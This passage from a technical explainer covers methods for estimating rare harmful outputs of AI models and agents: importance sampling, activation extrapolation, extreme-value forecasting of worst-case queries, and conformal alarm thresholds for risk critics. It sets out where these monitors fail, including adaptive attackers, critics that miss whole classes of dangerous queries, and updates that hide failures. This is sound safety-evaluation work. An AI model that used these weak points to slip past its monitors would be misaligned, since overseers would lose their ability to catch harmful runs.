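Some of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Others, called activation extrapolation, use the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The best of these splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many would produce the token.

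This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Suppose an output requires two internal signals to be unusually strong, and each is that strong on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If the signals are independent, the probability of the output is 1 in a million. If each signal is strong in half the cases where the other is, the probability is 1 in 2,000, and if they are never strong together, it is zero.

Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. The probability of one particular hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if they were random, even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

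Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs using known true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for those tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, gave estimates that were less biased but more scattered.

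Which method is best depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used is

$$r - \ln r - 1$$

where $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. Under this rule, activation extrapolation beat Parulekar and Liu's method because it erred on the high side. When they penalised both directions about equally, their own method usually won.

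The Alignment Research Center's latest method uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. They tested the method on simple networks with random weights and four hidden layers, each 256 units wide. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000. It beat all the alternatives tested until probabilities fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

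The guarantees cover only wide random networks whose inputs follow a known formula. Trained networks remain an open problem, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues think solving it will probably require information about how training shaped the weights. An agent's failures also depend on websites, tools and people, for which no formula exists.

### Extrapolating from the largest observed risks

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how bad the worst of many future queries will be. For each query in a small test set, they estimate the probability that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten largest probabilities and extend it to a larger number of queries.

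Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests a simple pattern for many distributions. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The formula they fit is

$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big) = A + B\ln n$$

where $A$ and $B$ come from the test data. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of $Q$ by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by a third again to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and to 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

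The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the second measurement were $10^{-4.5}$, about a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

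Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. None of the forecasts went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. The forecasts also assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the test queries, which isn't true of attackers who adapt to the model.

If a developer used a risk critic's scores in place of measured probabilities, selecting the ten highest would pick out many that are high by mistake and push the forecast up. If the critic also scored a whole class of dangerous queries near zero, extrapolation would still miss the risk from that class.

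### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold without assuming that the scores are accurate. SAFE, a failure detector for robots that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared with their TD calibration method, uses it. A common version caps false alarms on successful runs:

1. Collect $m$ successful runs that played no part in training the critic, and record the highest risk score in each.
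2. Choose the false-alarm rate to allow, $\alpha$.
3. Sort the recorded scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at number $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$ in the list, rounded up.

With 99 successful runs and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

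The guarantee of a 5% false-alarm rate holds only on average across possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, the actual rate for a particular threshold typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent or its tasks change.

Most importantly, the 5% cap on false alarms does not limit missed failures. A critic that outputs random numbers would meet the cap but detect only about 5% of failures. To cap the share of missed failures, the developer would have to apply the same procedure to failed runs. A 1% cap would take at least 99 failed runs, and those runs would have to be representative of future failures.

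Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 99% of harmful runs while flagging 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs:

| Type of run | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. A conformal threshold can guarantee that rate with 9,999 successful runs, which are easy to collect. Confirming the 99% detection rate is much harder because, by the $3/n$ rule, it takes about 300 harmful runs with none missed, and collecting those from ordinary use would take about three million runs.

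### Which errors each check can catch

The checks differ in which of the four main errors they can reveal:

| Check | Selection bias | Divergence | Accumulated error | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual on recorded data | No | Often, unless the scores are capped | Rarely | Only with new data |
| Importance sampling with real outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if repeated |
| Extrapolation from measured risks | Yes, for similar queries | Yes, for similar queries | Yes, for similar queries | No |
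| False-alarm rate at a conformal threshold | No | No | No | Partly |

The entries for importance sampling assume that the tests reach every important type of failure. Extrapolation can reveal an error only if the developer compares the extrapolated forecast with the critic's. Estimation from a model's internals isn't in the table because it doesn't yet work well enough on trained agents.

A conformal threshold can make some scoring errors harmless but leave them undetected. If accumulated error halves every score, the threshold halves too, and the same runs trigger alarms. Drift may change the false-alarm rate, which developers can measure easily because successful runs are plentiful. But an update that makes the agent's failures harder to recognise could leave that rate unchanged.

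Comparing scores with real outcomes shows that a critic is wrong, but not why. In a simulator, a few more experiments can narrow down the cause:

- **Selection bias:** Execute randomly chosen actions as well as the lowest-scoring ones. If the scores are accurate for the random choices but too low for the others, the bias comes from choosing by score.
- **Divergence:** Continue training on the same data. Estimates that keep growing, or that depend heavily on the starting weights, point to unstable updates.
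- **Accumulated error:** Start runs at different distances from failure. If the scores are accurate near failure but get worse further away, errors are probably building up along the way.
- **Drift:** Repeat the same tests before and after an update to the agent.
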